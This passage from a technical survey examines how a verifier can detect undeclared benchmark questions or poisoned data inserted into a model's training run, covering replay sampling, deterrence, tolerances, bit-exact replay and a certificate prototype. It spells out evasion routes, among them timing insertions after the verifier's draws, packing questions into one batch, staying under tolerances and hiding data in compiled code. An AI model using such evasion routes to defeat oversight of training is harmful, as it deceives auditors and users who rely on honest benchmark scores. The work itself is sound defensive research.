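N is the number of items, d is the number of defective ones, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. With β = 0.05, the formula gives the 95% column of the table above. For example, if a store has 100 containers and a thief would have to empty eight of them to get a significant quantity, the approximation gives a sample of 32 containers, and the exact formula gives 31.

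*Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models the worst case for an inspector, in which an operator takes all the material from as few items as possible. The worst case for a verifier of training is similar, because a careful trainer would put all the questions in as few segments as possible.

The two cases differ in how small that number can be. A container holds a limited amount of material, so diverting a significant quantity may require many defective items, and a modest sample will then probably include one. A training segment has no comparable limit. Even a single batch in the GPT-2 example can hold about 4,900 questions of 100 tokens, which is more than most benchmarks contain. The verifier therefore has to plan for one bad segment, which is the hardest case to detect.

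### Keeping the draws hidden

These formulas assume that the trainer cannot predict which segments the verifier will replay. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) examines this condition in a scheme where one scientist trains a small model and another verifies the run. The trainer saves a checkpoint every 50 updates. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a single hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass, and so cannot change them later without the verifier noticing. The verifier then chooses segments to replay using a random number generated after the trainer publishes the hash, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

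If the first scientist skipped a share s of the segments and made up the results, k replays detect this with probability

P ≥ 1 − (1 − s)^k

If the scientist fabricated 10% of the run, replaying 29 segments gives at least a 95% chance of detecting the fabrication, whether the run has 300 segments or 300,000. This bound comes from the same counting argument, but multiplies the chances of a miss over the verifier's draws instead of over the bad segments. It roughly matched the experiments, which used models with at most 500,000 weights.

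Replaying such a fixed number of segments takes little compute and protects against someone who fakes a sizeable share of a long run. It does little to catch a handful of inserted questions, because s is then tiny. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a scientist who tampers with a single segment gets caught only if the verifier draws that segment. With ten replays per run, the chance of drawing it was between 1.5% and 12%, depending on the number of segments in the run.

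The bound also requires the draws to stay hidden until the trainer has committed to the whole run. In SciCheck, the verifier announces them after each pass so that the trainer can delete unneeded checkpoints, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But the total number of draws is fixed, so a trainer who has seen all ten knows that there will be no more checks. The trainer could wait for that point and then insert test questions without risk. In a run with 25 passes through the data, there is about a two in three chance that all ten draws fall before the last pass.

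The experiments did not test this weakness, because none of the simulated attackers reacted to the draws. Nguyen and colleagues propose to fix it by deciding separately for each segment, with the same probability each time, whether to replay it, so that earlier draws can't be used to predict later ones. The drawback is that the number of replays varies. A verifier who replays each of 18 segments with probability 1/18 has the same chance of finding a single bad segment as one who always replays exactly one, but has a 36% chance of replaying nothing.

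Choi and colleagues' protocol avoids this problem if the verifier waits for the complete transcript before drawing any segments, but the trainer has to store every checkpoint until then.

### Checking some parts more than others

A verifier does not have to check every part of a run at the same rate. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, consider unequal rates in a system for verifying differentially private training. This kind of training adds random noise to the updates to limit what the model reveals about any one person's data. The noise makes the model worse, so a trainer may be tempted to cheat. A secure processor recomputes a random sample of the updates, 10% of them in the main setting, and the trainer has to submit each update before learning whether the processor will check it. If p_t is the probability of checking update t, the detection probability is

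P = 1 − ∏ (1 − p_t)

where the product runs over the bad updates. Ge and colleagues suggest checking more often in the phases of training where cheating is worth more, and less often elsewhere, at the same total cost. The expected number of checks is the sum of all the p_t, so with a fixed budget, a higher rate in one place always means a lower rate somewhere else. If the trainer benefits equally from every position, equal rates are best, because the trainer would otherwise choose the position with the lowest rate.

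Proof-of-Learning has the verifier replay the largest weight changes. Jia and colleagues were concerned with forgers who try to save compute, for example by training briefly with a very high learning rate or by jumping from one set of weights to another. Both tend to produce unusually large changes, so the verifier spends its limited compute where such a forger is most likely to have left errors.

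Replaying the segments with the largest weight changes is a poor way to find undeclared questions. In the GPT-2 example, twenty short questions are unlikely to make a whole segment's weight change stand out. The rule is also predictable, so a trainer can measure the weight changes and put the questions in a segment where the change is small. These segments are often late in training, when the learning rate is lower (in the GPT-2 experiment, it fell by a factor of ten). The rule would therefore tend to steer the verifier away from the end of the run, where the effect of a few exposures has less time to fade.

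Jia and colleagues also calculate how likely a given data point is to appear in the verifier's sample at least once. If there are E passes of S updates each, and the verifier replays Q stretches of k updates in each pass, the probability is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

They use this to estimate how much data the trainer has to hand over, assuming for simplicity that all data points are equally likely to be in the sample. If the draws are truly random, the same formula applies to a trainer who inserts questions once in every pass. If each of five passes has 18 segments and the verifier replays one per pass, the detection probability is 25%. Replay still uses only 5.6% of the training compute, but detection is more likely because the trainer has created five bad segments instead of one.

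Choi and colleagues' protocol also uses the random replays as a baseline for judging which weight changes are unusually large. If a trainer added data to every segment, no weight change would stand out because all of them would be larger, but any random replay could reveal the addition.

The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses another way to falsify a transcript, in which a trainer splices together the records of two training runs and presents them as one. The only discrepancy is at the splice, which Baker and colleagues think random sampling is unlikely to find, so they recommend running low-compute tests on every segment instead. These tests can detect a splice because the model suddenly lacks any memory of the data that supposedly came before it. Undeclared benchmark questions leave no such gap in the model's memory of the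 declared data, so a low-compute test would have to look for memory of the questions themselves.

The best places for extra replays depend on the trainer's goal. The attackers that Ge and colleagues simulated tried to push the noisy model towards a better one trained without noise. For the two language models they studied, this worked best 10% to 20% of the way through training. A trainer who wants the model to remember test answers has more reason to act late.

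A fine-tuning stage at the end of training is often short enough to replay completely. If the GPT-2 trainer added a stage of 10 million tokens, replaying all of it would take about 0.1% of the compute used for pretraining, and the verifier would be certain to include any bad update. The trainer would then have to insert the questions during pretraining, where raising a score generally takes more exposures. Full replay is less practical for a model with a long reinforcement learning stage, which may use a large share of the total compute.

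*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to audit a company that fine-tunes models for them, also recommends fitting the sample to the threats the customer cares about most. This approach relies on the attacker not knowing the customer's priorities when it attacks. A private customer may be able to keep them secret. Under a regulation or a treaty, the two sides would probably have to agree on the sampling procedure in advance, so the verifier could hide which segments it drew but not the sampling rates.

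### When a small chance of detection deters

A verifier may not need a high detection probability if the trainer has a lot to lose by being caught. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the official objective of nuclear safeguards, which includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The same reasoning applies to a trainer who lies only when detection seems unlikely.

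Suppose that cheating brings the trainer a gain of G. If the verifier detects it, the trainer loses this gain and also pays a penalty of L. Cheating is then unprofitable on average if P·L is greater than (1 − P)·G, or in other words if

L > G · (1 − P) / P

With a detection probability of 1%, the penalty has to exceed 99 times the gain. If one of 18 segments is replayed and only one is bad, the penalty has to exceed 17 times the gain. With a 10% detection probability, it has to exceed 9 times the gain, and at 50%, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough.

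The calculation assumes that the trainer cares only about the average outcome. A start-up that will close without a good benchmark result may accept a large risk, because no fine can take more than it has. An established developer has more to lose, since one detection could make customers doubt the scores of all its models. Such a developer also takes the risk repeatedly. If it cheats in every run and the verifier replays one of 18 segments each time, the chance of at least one detection passes 95% after 53 runs.

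False alarms limit how large the penalty can reasonably be. The IAEA's technical advisers included the probability of a false alarm among the four terms they considered when quantifying the safeguards objective. SciCheck rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. If every rejection automatically led to a penalty of 99 times the gain from cheating, an honest trainer could lose, on average, more than four times what a cheat stood to gain. Few developers would agree to that. Choi and colleagues instead treat a failed replay as a reason to investigate further, for example by replaying the segment several more times. This should reduce false alarms but would use more compute.

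The size of the gain matters as much as the penalty. Ge and colleagues tolerate rare cheating on the grounds that it brings little benefit. With a 10% checking rate, their system would have a 99.5% chance of detecting 50 bad updates, but only a 10% chance of detecting a single one. In their tests, 50 manipulated updates, about 1% of a run or less, improved performance by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. This result may not apply to inserted test questions, because their attackers were trying to improve the model in general, whereas a trainer who inserts the questions from a 30-question exam needs to change only a few answers.

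The deterrence formula can also show how to distribute replays when some positions are worth more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that inserting questions in either of the last two of 18 segments brings four times the gain of inserting them anywhere else, and that the verifier can run four replays on average. If the verifier checks every segment with a probability of 22%, deterring a trainer from using the last two requires a penalty of 14 times the smaller gain. If it instead checks each of those two with a probability of 48% and each of the other sixteen with a probability of 19%, a penalty of about 4.3 times the smaller gain is enough to deter insertion in any segment. The verifier can publish these rates because they leave no position more attractive to a trainer than the others.

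## Experiments on whether replaying a segment reveals a few added items

Even if the verifier picks the segment containing undeclared questions, replaying it reveals them only if the resulting weights differ noticeably from the recorded ones. Honest runs of the same training can also produce different weights, so the effect of the questions has to be distinguishable from this ordinary variation.

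### Why honest runs differ

Computers usually store the values used in training with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. This method, called floating-point arithmetic, makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

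Developers train large models on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum into parts, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same two models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same data order, random seed and software. Repeating a run on one type gave identical results, but the results differed between types. An image classifier's accuracy was 89.9%, 90.2% or 90.7%, depending on the GPU. The types differ in their computing units and memory, so they split and order the sums differently.

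The number of GPUs also matters, because the GPUs in a cluster divide the sums among themselves. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed some of its predicted tokens even before any training. In a 4-bit number format, which makes training cheaper, 18 times as many tokens changed as in a common 16-bit format. Switching to such formats could therefore make replays noisier.

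A verifier rarely has a copy of the trainer's cluster and so needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. Choi and colleagues measure the difference for segment i as

D = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) / 2 ]

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is where the replay ends. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. D is the distance between the two end points divided by the average distance that the original run and the replay moved the weights during the segment. It is 0 if the end points are identical and reaches its maximum of 2 if the two runs moved in opposite directions.

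A segment counts as reproducible if D stays below a tolerance ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, where the probability is taken over hardware noise. Lowering ε lets the verifier catch smaller deviations but also makes it reject more honest trainers. Choi and colleagues use the distance between repeated honest runs as a guide to choosing ε, and do not fix one value for all models.

### Adding data to one segment

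To test whether replay reveals undeclared data, Choi and colleagues trained the running example's GPT-2 model and tampered with the first, tenth or last of its 18 segments. They added either 50% more data from the same collection of web text or 5% more from a different source, program code from GitHub. They then replayed the segment on the declared data alone and compared the end points, using four random seeds. In both versions, the end points were clearly farther apart than those of honest runs.

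They repeated the test on Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million weights, adding 1/32 more data from the same source to the first, middle or last of 143 segments. Replay again separated the tampered segments from the honest ones. This test is harder than the GitHub test because the addition is a smaller share of the segment and resembles the declared data.

Even so, these additions are enormous compared with a few test questions. A GPT-2 segment has 491.52 million tokens, so 5% of it is 24.576 million. The twenty questions of the running example have 2,000 tokens in total, and

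24,576,000 / 2,000 = 12,288

The smaller GPT-2 addition is therefore about 12,000 times the size of the running example and could hold about 246,000 questions of 100 tokens each. The 50% addition is about 123,000 times the size of the running example. The Pythia addition's share of its segment is still 7,680 times the twenty questions' share of theirs. Choi and colleagues call their additions small, which is fair for a verifier who worries about a hidden dataset, but their experiments did not measure whether replay can detect a handful of items.

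These results are hard to extrapolate to smaller changes. In the running example, only one of the segment's 1,000 updates is altered, and the questions make up 0.4% of that update's tokens. Up to 999 honest updates then follow before the verifier compares the weights. Those updates may amplify the difference or shrink it, but hardware noise also builds up over them. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on different GPUs drifted further apart as training went on. A deviation that would be obvious right after the altered update could be lost in this noise by the end of the segment.

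### The weight-change plot

Choi and colleagues also plotted the distance between consecutive checkpoints to help the verifier choose which segments to replay. Extra data usually adds updates, which move the weights further, and the tampered GPT-2 segments appeared as spikes in the plot. For Pythia, they report a suspicious spike only for the segment in the middle of training, so an addition that a replay would reveal does not always show up in the plot.

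A trainer can also hide an addition by removing some declared data, so that the segment has the usual number of updates and its weight change looks normal. Choi and colleagues have a separate test for missing data, but it checks for a missing fraction of a segment and is unlikely to detect the removal of 2,000 tokens. A trainer who adds twenty questions to an existing batch adds no update, so there is little extra weight change to hide.

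Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. They say this after discussing how a verifier can find the segments worth replaying, so their statement does not settle whether replaying one of the altered segments would reveal the added data.

### How loose a tolerance can become

SciCheck, the scheme in which one scientist checks another's training run, sets its tolerance automatically. The verifier trains a reference model, replays segments of that run and takes ten times the largest error found, with a minimum of 0.0001. The error is the distance between the replayed and recorded weights at the end of a segment, divided by the distance the weights moved during the replay.

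Nguyen and colleagues tested this on their small networks. For an image classifier whose GPU calculations were not exactly repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the reference run. In one test, a simulated cheat computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 updates and made up the rest. The segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. If a verifier can overlook 15 missing updates out of 50, it will probably also overlook a few extra examples in a single update. The tolerance was already too strict for some honest trainers, since the classifier's replays wrongly rejected 3% of honest runs.

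Replay caught every run in which the scientist had corrupted the training data, even when the corruption affected only 10% of the examples. The corrupted examples were spread over the whole run and altered every update. Nguyen and colleagues expect replay to catch data from outside the agreed dataset too, but did not test this directly.

Loose tolerances are also open to deliberate abuse, and researchers have shown that a dishonest trainer can defeat the distance tolerances used in Proof-of-Learning.

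### Comparing gradients

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model, compares gradients instead of measuring the distance between weights. A gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss on a batch changes as that weight changes. Training uses it to compute each update. The verifier replays an interval of updates, then computes the gradient on one batch twice, first with the replayed weights and then with the recorded ones. The two gradients should be almost equal if the trainer was honest.

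To set the tolerance, Su and colleagues ran honest training on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one from AMD before the checks began. They measured how much the gradients differed at each weight and recorded percentiles of these differences, from the smallest to the largest. They set each percentile's limit at three times its recorded value, and an interval fails if any percentile exceeds its limit. Checking percentiles is more likely to catch a large deviation in a few weights than checking a single overall distance, which can hide it. Before tripling, the limits rejected at most 0.433% of honest updates in any test. The tripled limits rejected at most 1.1%, even when calibrated on a different dataset or GPU.

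One of their tests is closer to the case of a few added items than any in the earlier work. The simulated trainer changed a single token in the input to two language models, Qwen3-4B and BERT, and the verifier detected every change. For intervals of one update, the gradient differences were typically about 700 times the limit for Qwen3-4B and 1,000 times for BERT. The input limits in the Qwen3-4B tests ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, so one token was 0.8% of the input at the shortest limit and 0.2% at the longest. In the running example, the twenty questions are 0.4% of a batch. With differences several hundred times the limit, a verifier who replayed the right update would have a good chance of noticing the questions.

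That comparison is only approximate, because changing a token affects the model's predictions for all later tokens, while adding a question leaves the rest of the batch unchanged. The Qwen3-4B tests also trained only part of the model, and pretraining on a large cluster may be noisier.

Su and colleagues then simulated a trainer who knows the tolerance and stays within it. The trainer chose 100 examples where the model was nearly undecided and tried to change its answers to them. In each of 100 updates, it pushed the model towards the wrong answers as strongly as the verification method allowed. The table gives the share of answers that changed in Qwen3-4B. The first test compares the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning.

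| Updates per interval | Weight distance | OVIG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

Over long intervals, a trainer could tamper enough to change answers it had picked in advance and still pass the weight-distance test. The GPT-2 segments have 1,000 updates, so this kind of test may be a poor way to detect a few test questions in them. The models and tolerances differ, however, and an image classifier in the same experiments was much easier to manipulate. Even at one update per interval, 60% of its answers were changed.

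Su and colleagues also report that Choi and colleagues' method failed to stop the attack, which changed 86% of answers, the same as with no verification. But they used only the method's memorization test, over ten updates, and left out replay. The result therefore confirms that memorization of declared data is weak evidence against tampering, but does not show how the full protocol would perform.

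The simulated trainer has almost the same aim as one who leaks test questions, since both want to change the model's answers to a few chosen items. Under OVIG's limit, the push towards the chosen answers was on average about 180,000 times weaker than without verification. This suggests that a trainer who stays within the limit gains almost nothing, at least over 100 updates. Nobody has run the experiment with benchmark questions and their correct answers.

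With five verifiers, 5% of the run checked and intervals of 2,000 updates, the system used 14.3% more computation than training without verification. This figure excludes the one-time computation needed to set the tolerance.

OVIG covers only what Su and colleagues call "gradient-visible deviations", which change the gradients enough to exceed the limit. They also exclude attacks on the optimizer's internal values, assume that most of the verifiers are honest, and warn that a limit set for one kind of training may not hold for another. The restriction to visible deviations may matter less for test questions, because a change too small to affect the gradients is probably also too small to raise a score.

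### Exact replay

If the replay and the record match bit for bit, the verifier needs no tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across different GPUs by training with 64-bit numbers and rounding to 32 bits after each layer's calculation. Rounding removes most hardware noise because the noise starts in the last few digits, but it fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers. For example, if one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

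The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near such a boundary, and the verifier copies those choices. Srivastava and colleagues tested this method on an image classifier with 23 million weights, trained from scratch, and on GPT-2, fine-tuned on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. All pairs of the three GPU types produced identical weights, and the verifier had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per update.

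A dishonest trainer could try to steer the model by choosing how values are rounded. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer very little control over the model, because every model the trainer could reach this way still comes from the declared data and settings. They did not test this claim against a trainer who deliberately manipulates the log.

Another approach is to fix the order of the additions on all hardware. *Verde* (2025) introduced a library of operations that does this. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), who work at Gensyn, a company that develops the library, used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay an update of this run on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the published result. The researchers also had to standardize how numbers very close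 to zero are treated and how random numbers are generated, since both vary between chips, and make the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs.

Rhyner and colleagues make the sums exact, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Numbers in the 4-bit format they use have so few digits that an ordinary 32-bit sum often needs no rounding. Their software checks for this with little computation, and uses a slower exact method when the check fails or would rarely succeed. Over 200 updates of a model with 8 billion weights, the results were identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. On the AMD GPUs, they also stayed identical when the number and arrangement of GPUs changed.

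| Method | Largest model with matching runs | Effect on training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | 1.2 to 1.4 times as long |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion weights, 200 updates | 1.1 to 1.8 times as long |

The baselines differ, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

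Exact replay can reveal even a single test question added to the replayed segment. One changed token in a batch affects the gradient for a large share of the weights, so it almost certainly changes at least one bit among millions or billions of stored numbers. If the trainer has published a hash of the weights after each update, the verifier only needs to compare hashes. Donaghy and colleagues also hash the optimizer's internal values, which they store with more digits than the weights, so a change that disappears when a weight is rounded could still show up in those values.

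With bit-for-bit matching, a verifier who replays the update containing the added questions can therefore detect twenty as easily as twenty million, so only the sampling rate limits detection. This conclusion comes from the arithmetic rather than from an experiment with inserted questions. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar argument about planted backdoors, which may require only a few data points and which they say heuristic methods could miss.

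### Hardware and storage

The trainer has to use reproducible arithmetic for the whole run, because it cannot know which updates the verifier will choose. If this makes training take 5.2 times as long, the extra computation would be enough to replay the entire run about four times with ordinary arithmetic, and few developers of large models would accept that. The 12% to 60% increase that Rhyner and colleagues measured with larger inputs is more realistic, but they have shown matching results only for short runs in one number format.

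Exact replay takes much less compute if the verifier uses the same type of GPU in the same arrangement. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% slowdown for a version of Megatron Core, a library for training large models, that gives identical results when the same configuration is rerun. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is already deterministic from end to end. For models of this size, however, the verifier would need access to a large cluster of matching GPUs. Choi and colleagues suggest a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections, though they propose it to keep the trainer's data confidential.

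*Hawkeye* (2026) describes a method that reduces this dependence on matching hardware. The method reproduces the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit on a CPU, without changing the trainer's software. The verifier only needs to know which GPU the trainer used. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training but not the only one, so a complete replay would also have to reproduce the other operations bit for bit.

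For GPT-2, the rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues took 18 to 22 megabytes of storage per update, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights as in Proof-of-Learning. But their batches had only 512 tokens, and the log grows with the number of tokens. A batch in the running example has 960 times as many, so its log would take about 17 to 21 gigabytes, and the logs for all 18,000 updates would take more than 300 terabytes. Saving the weights after every update would take less space at that batch size.

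A run that does its additions in a fixed order needs no such log. Donaghy and colleagues publish a hash for each update and a checkpoint for every hundredth update. Each checkpoint stores two bytes per weight, plus eight bytes per weight for the optimizer's values, and takes about 16 gigabytes. The run's roughly 810 checkpoints take about 13 terabytes. Saving one after every update would take 1.3 petabytes.

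Wider spacing between checkpoints saves storage but makes it slower to check a particular update. Most updates in the OPEN-1B run took about 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, or roughly 22 minutes on a single GPU of the same type. To check an update between two checkpoints, a verifier first has to replay the updates that lead up to it, which takes up to about 37 hours on one GPU. The published hashes let the verifier check each of these updates as it replays them. The verifier can skip these extra replays if the scheme records every update, as Liu and Sharma's prototype does.

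## A prototype that records every update and replays one in a hundred

Liu and Sharma built their prototype for machine-learning research, where readers can rarely afford to retrain a model to check a paper's claims. During training, a program on the trainer's own computers logs every update, replays about one in a hundred almost immediately, and writes the results to a file called a certificate. The verifier can check the certificate without repeating any training. Each replay uses the same hardware as the original update, so differences between GPU types don't matter.

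### Recording an update

The certificate starts with hashes of the initial weights, the optimizer's initial values and the update function, which is the compiled program that turns the current weights and a batch of data into new weights. It also contains a number that identifies the run and that the trainer cannot reuse. The recording program then goes through the following steps for each update:

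1. It hashes the declared batch, and records fingerprints (short summaries) of the weights and the optimizer's values before the update.
2. After the trainer has run the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer values.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record and a secret key that keeps changing. The hash determines a number between 0 and 1, and the program selects the update for replay if this number is at most 0.01.
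4. If it selects the update, it runs the declared update function on the declared batch and compares the result with the recorded one.
5. It signs the record and adds it to the chain. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can later change a record without breaking the chain.

The trainer has to commit to an update before learning whether the program will replay it. If selection didn't depend on a secret key, the trainer could try small variations of a dishonest update until one escaped selection. Every update has the same 1% chance of being replayed, as suggested for SciCheck.

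The fingerprints at the end of one update must match those at the start of the next, and the released model must match a recorded checkpoint. This prevents a trainer from running unrecorded updates, either between two recorded ones or after the last one. An undeclared test question can therefore enter only through a recorded update, where a replay can expose it.

### Searching the declared data

The certificate also lets anyone ask whether the declared data contain a particular passage, even if the trainer keeps the data private. The program uses a rolling hash, which covers every stretch of L consecutive tokens in a batch. If the tokens are the numbers d₁, d₂ and so on, the hash of the stretch that starts at position r is

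h(r) = d₍r₎ · a^(L−1) + d₍r+1₎ · a^(L−2) + … + d₍r+L−1₎ (mod p)

Here a is a fixed number, p is a large prime, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The program can compute each hash from the previous one by removing the first token and adding the next:

h(r+1) = a · ( h(r) − d₍r₎ · a^(L−1) ) + d₍r+L₎ (mod p)

For example, take the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1 with L = 3, a = 10 and p = 97. The first stretch gives 314, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 97. For the next stretch, 10 · (23 − 300) + 1 = −2,769, which leaves 44, the same remainder as 141. This method takes only a few operations per token, however long the stretches are.

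To look for a test question, a person converts it to tokens the way the trainer did, hashes a stretch of L tokens and searches the certificate for that hash. Identical stretches always have identical hashes, so if the hash is missing, the declared data do not contain that stretch. If it is present, they almost certainly do, although two different stretches can occasionally share a hash. The search has the usual limits of exact matching and also misses questions shorter than L tokens.

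A missing hash shows only that the trainer did not declare the question. The replays have to provide the evidence that the trainer did not use it anyway.

### What a replay compares

Storing all the weights after every update would take too much space. The program instead multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns, chosen at random before training, and hashes the much smaller result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. They prove that a change to one row of weights can leave a sketch with l columns unaltered only if it changes at least l + 1 weights in that row. With a row of 1,000 weights and a sketch of 10 columns, a change must affect at least 11 weights to leave the sketch unaltered.

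During a replay, the program compares the sketch, one randomly chosen weight and all of the optimizer's values. The optimizer's values matter most for detecting an added question. Common optimizers such as Adam keep two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

β₁ and β₂ are fixed settings slightly below 1. An added question changes the gradient for a large share of the weights, so it also changes these averages. The replay, which uses only the declared batch, gives different values, and the program detects the mismatch.

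This matters for how much the theorem guarantees. Liu and Sharma prove that a run with k bad updates passes with probability at most ε^k, where, apart from a negligible term,

ε = max( 1 − c, 1 − c · g_min / N )

c is the chance that the program replays an update, N is the number of weights, and g_min is the smallest number of weights that an evasive change must affect. The second term is always the larger one. For a model with 100 million weights, c = 1% and g_min = 11, the guaranteed chance of detecting one bad update is only about one in a billion.

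That worst case requires a trainer who changes only the weights, in a way designed to leave the sketch unchanged, and keeps the optimizer's values correct. Ordinary training on an extra question changes the optimizer's values, so the first term applies, and the detection probability is at least 1 − (1 − c)^k, or 1 − 0.99^k at a 1% check rate. Plain gradient descent without momentum keeps no running averages, so the theorem gives only the weaker guarantee in that case, although an ordinary addition would almost certainly change the sketch.

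Liu and Sharma also tested whether changes to a model with 100 million weights could evade detection. They tried to change its predictions on chosen 64-token sequences while keeping its other predictions and the sketch the same. The sketch detected every modified model they report.

### Detection in the experiments

In the main detection test, Liu and Sharma added undeclared sequences to the training data, substituted them for declared ones, or left declared sequences out. They spread the changes evenly over the run and replayed 1% of updates. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and detection was nearly certain for the amounts of data they consider enough to poison a model.

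The method also detected additions more reliably than Choi and colleagues' method did. The comparison reflects the weakness of the older method's memorization tests and is less informative about the random replays that method also uses.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, trained on two GPUs, recording and replaying increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A verifier can check the certificate on a single processor core as it arrives, without storing all of it. Earlier replay schemes save full checkpoints much more often, which makes them slower.

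### The poisoning threshold

Liu and Sharma cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) for the amount of data that can poison a model. To study backdoors, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the text included 250 such documents at random positions, but the attack failed with 100.

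The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of documents needed hardly depended on the amount of clean data. If each document falls in a different update, replaying 1% of updates has a 92% chance of detecting at least one of the 250 bad updates.

The threshold for a backdoor is weak evidence of how many test questions it takes to raise a benchmark score. All 250 documents teach the model the same behaviour, whereas a trainer who cheats on a short benchmark may need the model to learn only five answers. In Opoku and Banahene's GSM8K leak, three passes of fine-tuning produced a large gain. Five questions in three passes affect at most 15 updates, so replaying one update in a hundred has at most a 14% chance of detecting any of them.

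### Few bad updates

At a 1% check rate, the guaranteed probability of detection is 1% for one bad update, 50% for 69, and 95% for 299. The table shows the same calculation for the twenty questions in the running example.

| How the trainer adds the questions | Bad updates | Detection probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once, all in one batch | 1 | 1% |
| Once, each in a different batch | 20 | 18% |
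| 12 times, all together in 12 batches | 12 | 11% |
| 12 times, every copy in a different batch | 240 | 91% |

The model sees each question 12 times in both of the last two cases, but the chance of detection is eight times higher if the trainer spreads the copies out. Liu and Sharma spread their insertions evenly, so the near-certain detection in their experiments does not apply to a trainer who concentrates the questions in a few batches. Even the 420,000 tokens of poisoned documents would fit into a single batch of the running example, and putting them there would reduce the detection probability from 92% to 1%.

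Concentrating the data in fewer updates may make it less effective. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the model has to see the behaviour in a certain number of successive updates. If the same is true of test answers, a trainer who put them all in one batch would lose some of the benefit. But a trainer who spread them over a dozen updates would still escape detection in 89% of runs.

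### What the verifier has to trust

The guarantee holds only if a trainer gets one attempt per run and an abandoned run counts as a failure. Otherwise, a trainer could stop whenever a replay exposed a bad update and start again. At a 1% check rate, 99% of runs with one bad update pass, and with twenty bad updates a trainer needs only 1.2 attempts on average. Liu and Sharma's estimate of 100 full training runs on average to get one that passes is far too high for a few insertions, since it corresponds to about 458 bad updates. The verifier therefore has to keep track of abandoned runs, especially for short fine-tuning runs, which take little compute to repeat.

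The verifier also has to trust the recording program, which runs on a computer that the trainer controls. A trainer who extracts the program's secret keys could sign a false certificate, and even replaying every update would not help. In the theoretical version of the protocol, a cryptographic proof shows that the recording program ran correctly. To run faster, the working version replaces this proof with obfuscated code that is meant to be hard to analyse or modify. Liu and Sharma call some of the program's protections "best-effort" and do not claim that it is fully secure. They asked an AI agent running Kimi K3 to use the program to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent failed after eight hours, but a determined company could spend far more time and money on an attack.

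The certificate covers only what happens after the starting point. The verifier has a copy of the starting weights, but in a fine-tuning run these can come from a model that has already seen the test questions. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier could find large amounts of hidden information by inspecting the starting weights. A few memorized questions would be much harder to find. For pretraining, the hash rule of Choi and colleagues avoids this problem because it fixes the random starting weights.

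A trainer might also hide test questions in the update function, as constants in the compiled code. Every replay would then use the same questions, so the results would match. Liu and Sharma measure and limit the function's size to prevent trainers from hiding data there, but the twenty questions of the running example would take only about 8 kilobytes, at four bytes per token. To exclude them, the limit would have to be very strict, or the verifier would have to read the code, which the protocol lets the trainer keep private. Nobody has tested this attack.

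### How a proof can cover every update

Random replays easily miss a single bad update because the error affects only one entry in a long record. Cryptographers avoid this problem by encoding the whole computation so that one wrong step affects almost every part of the encoding.

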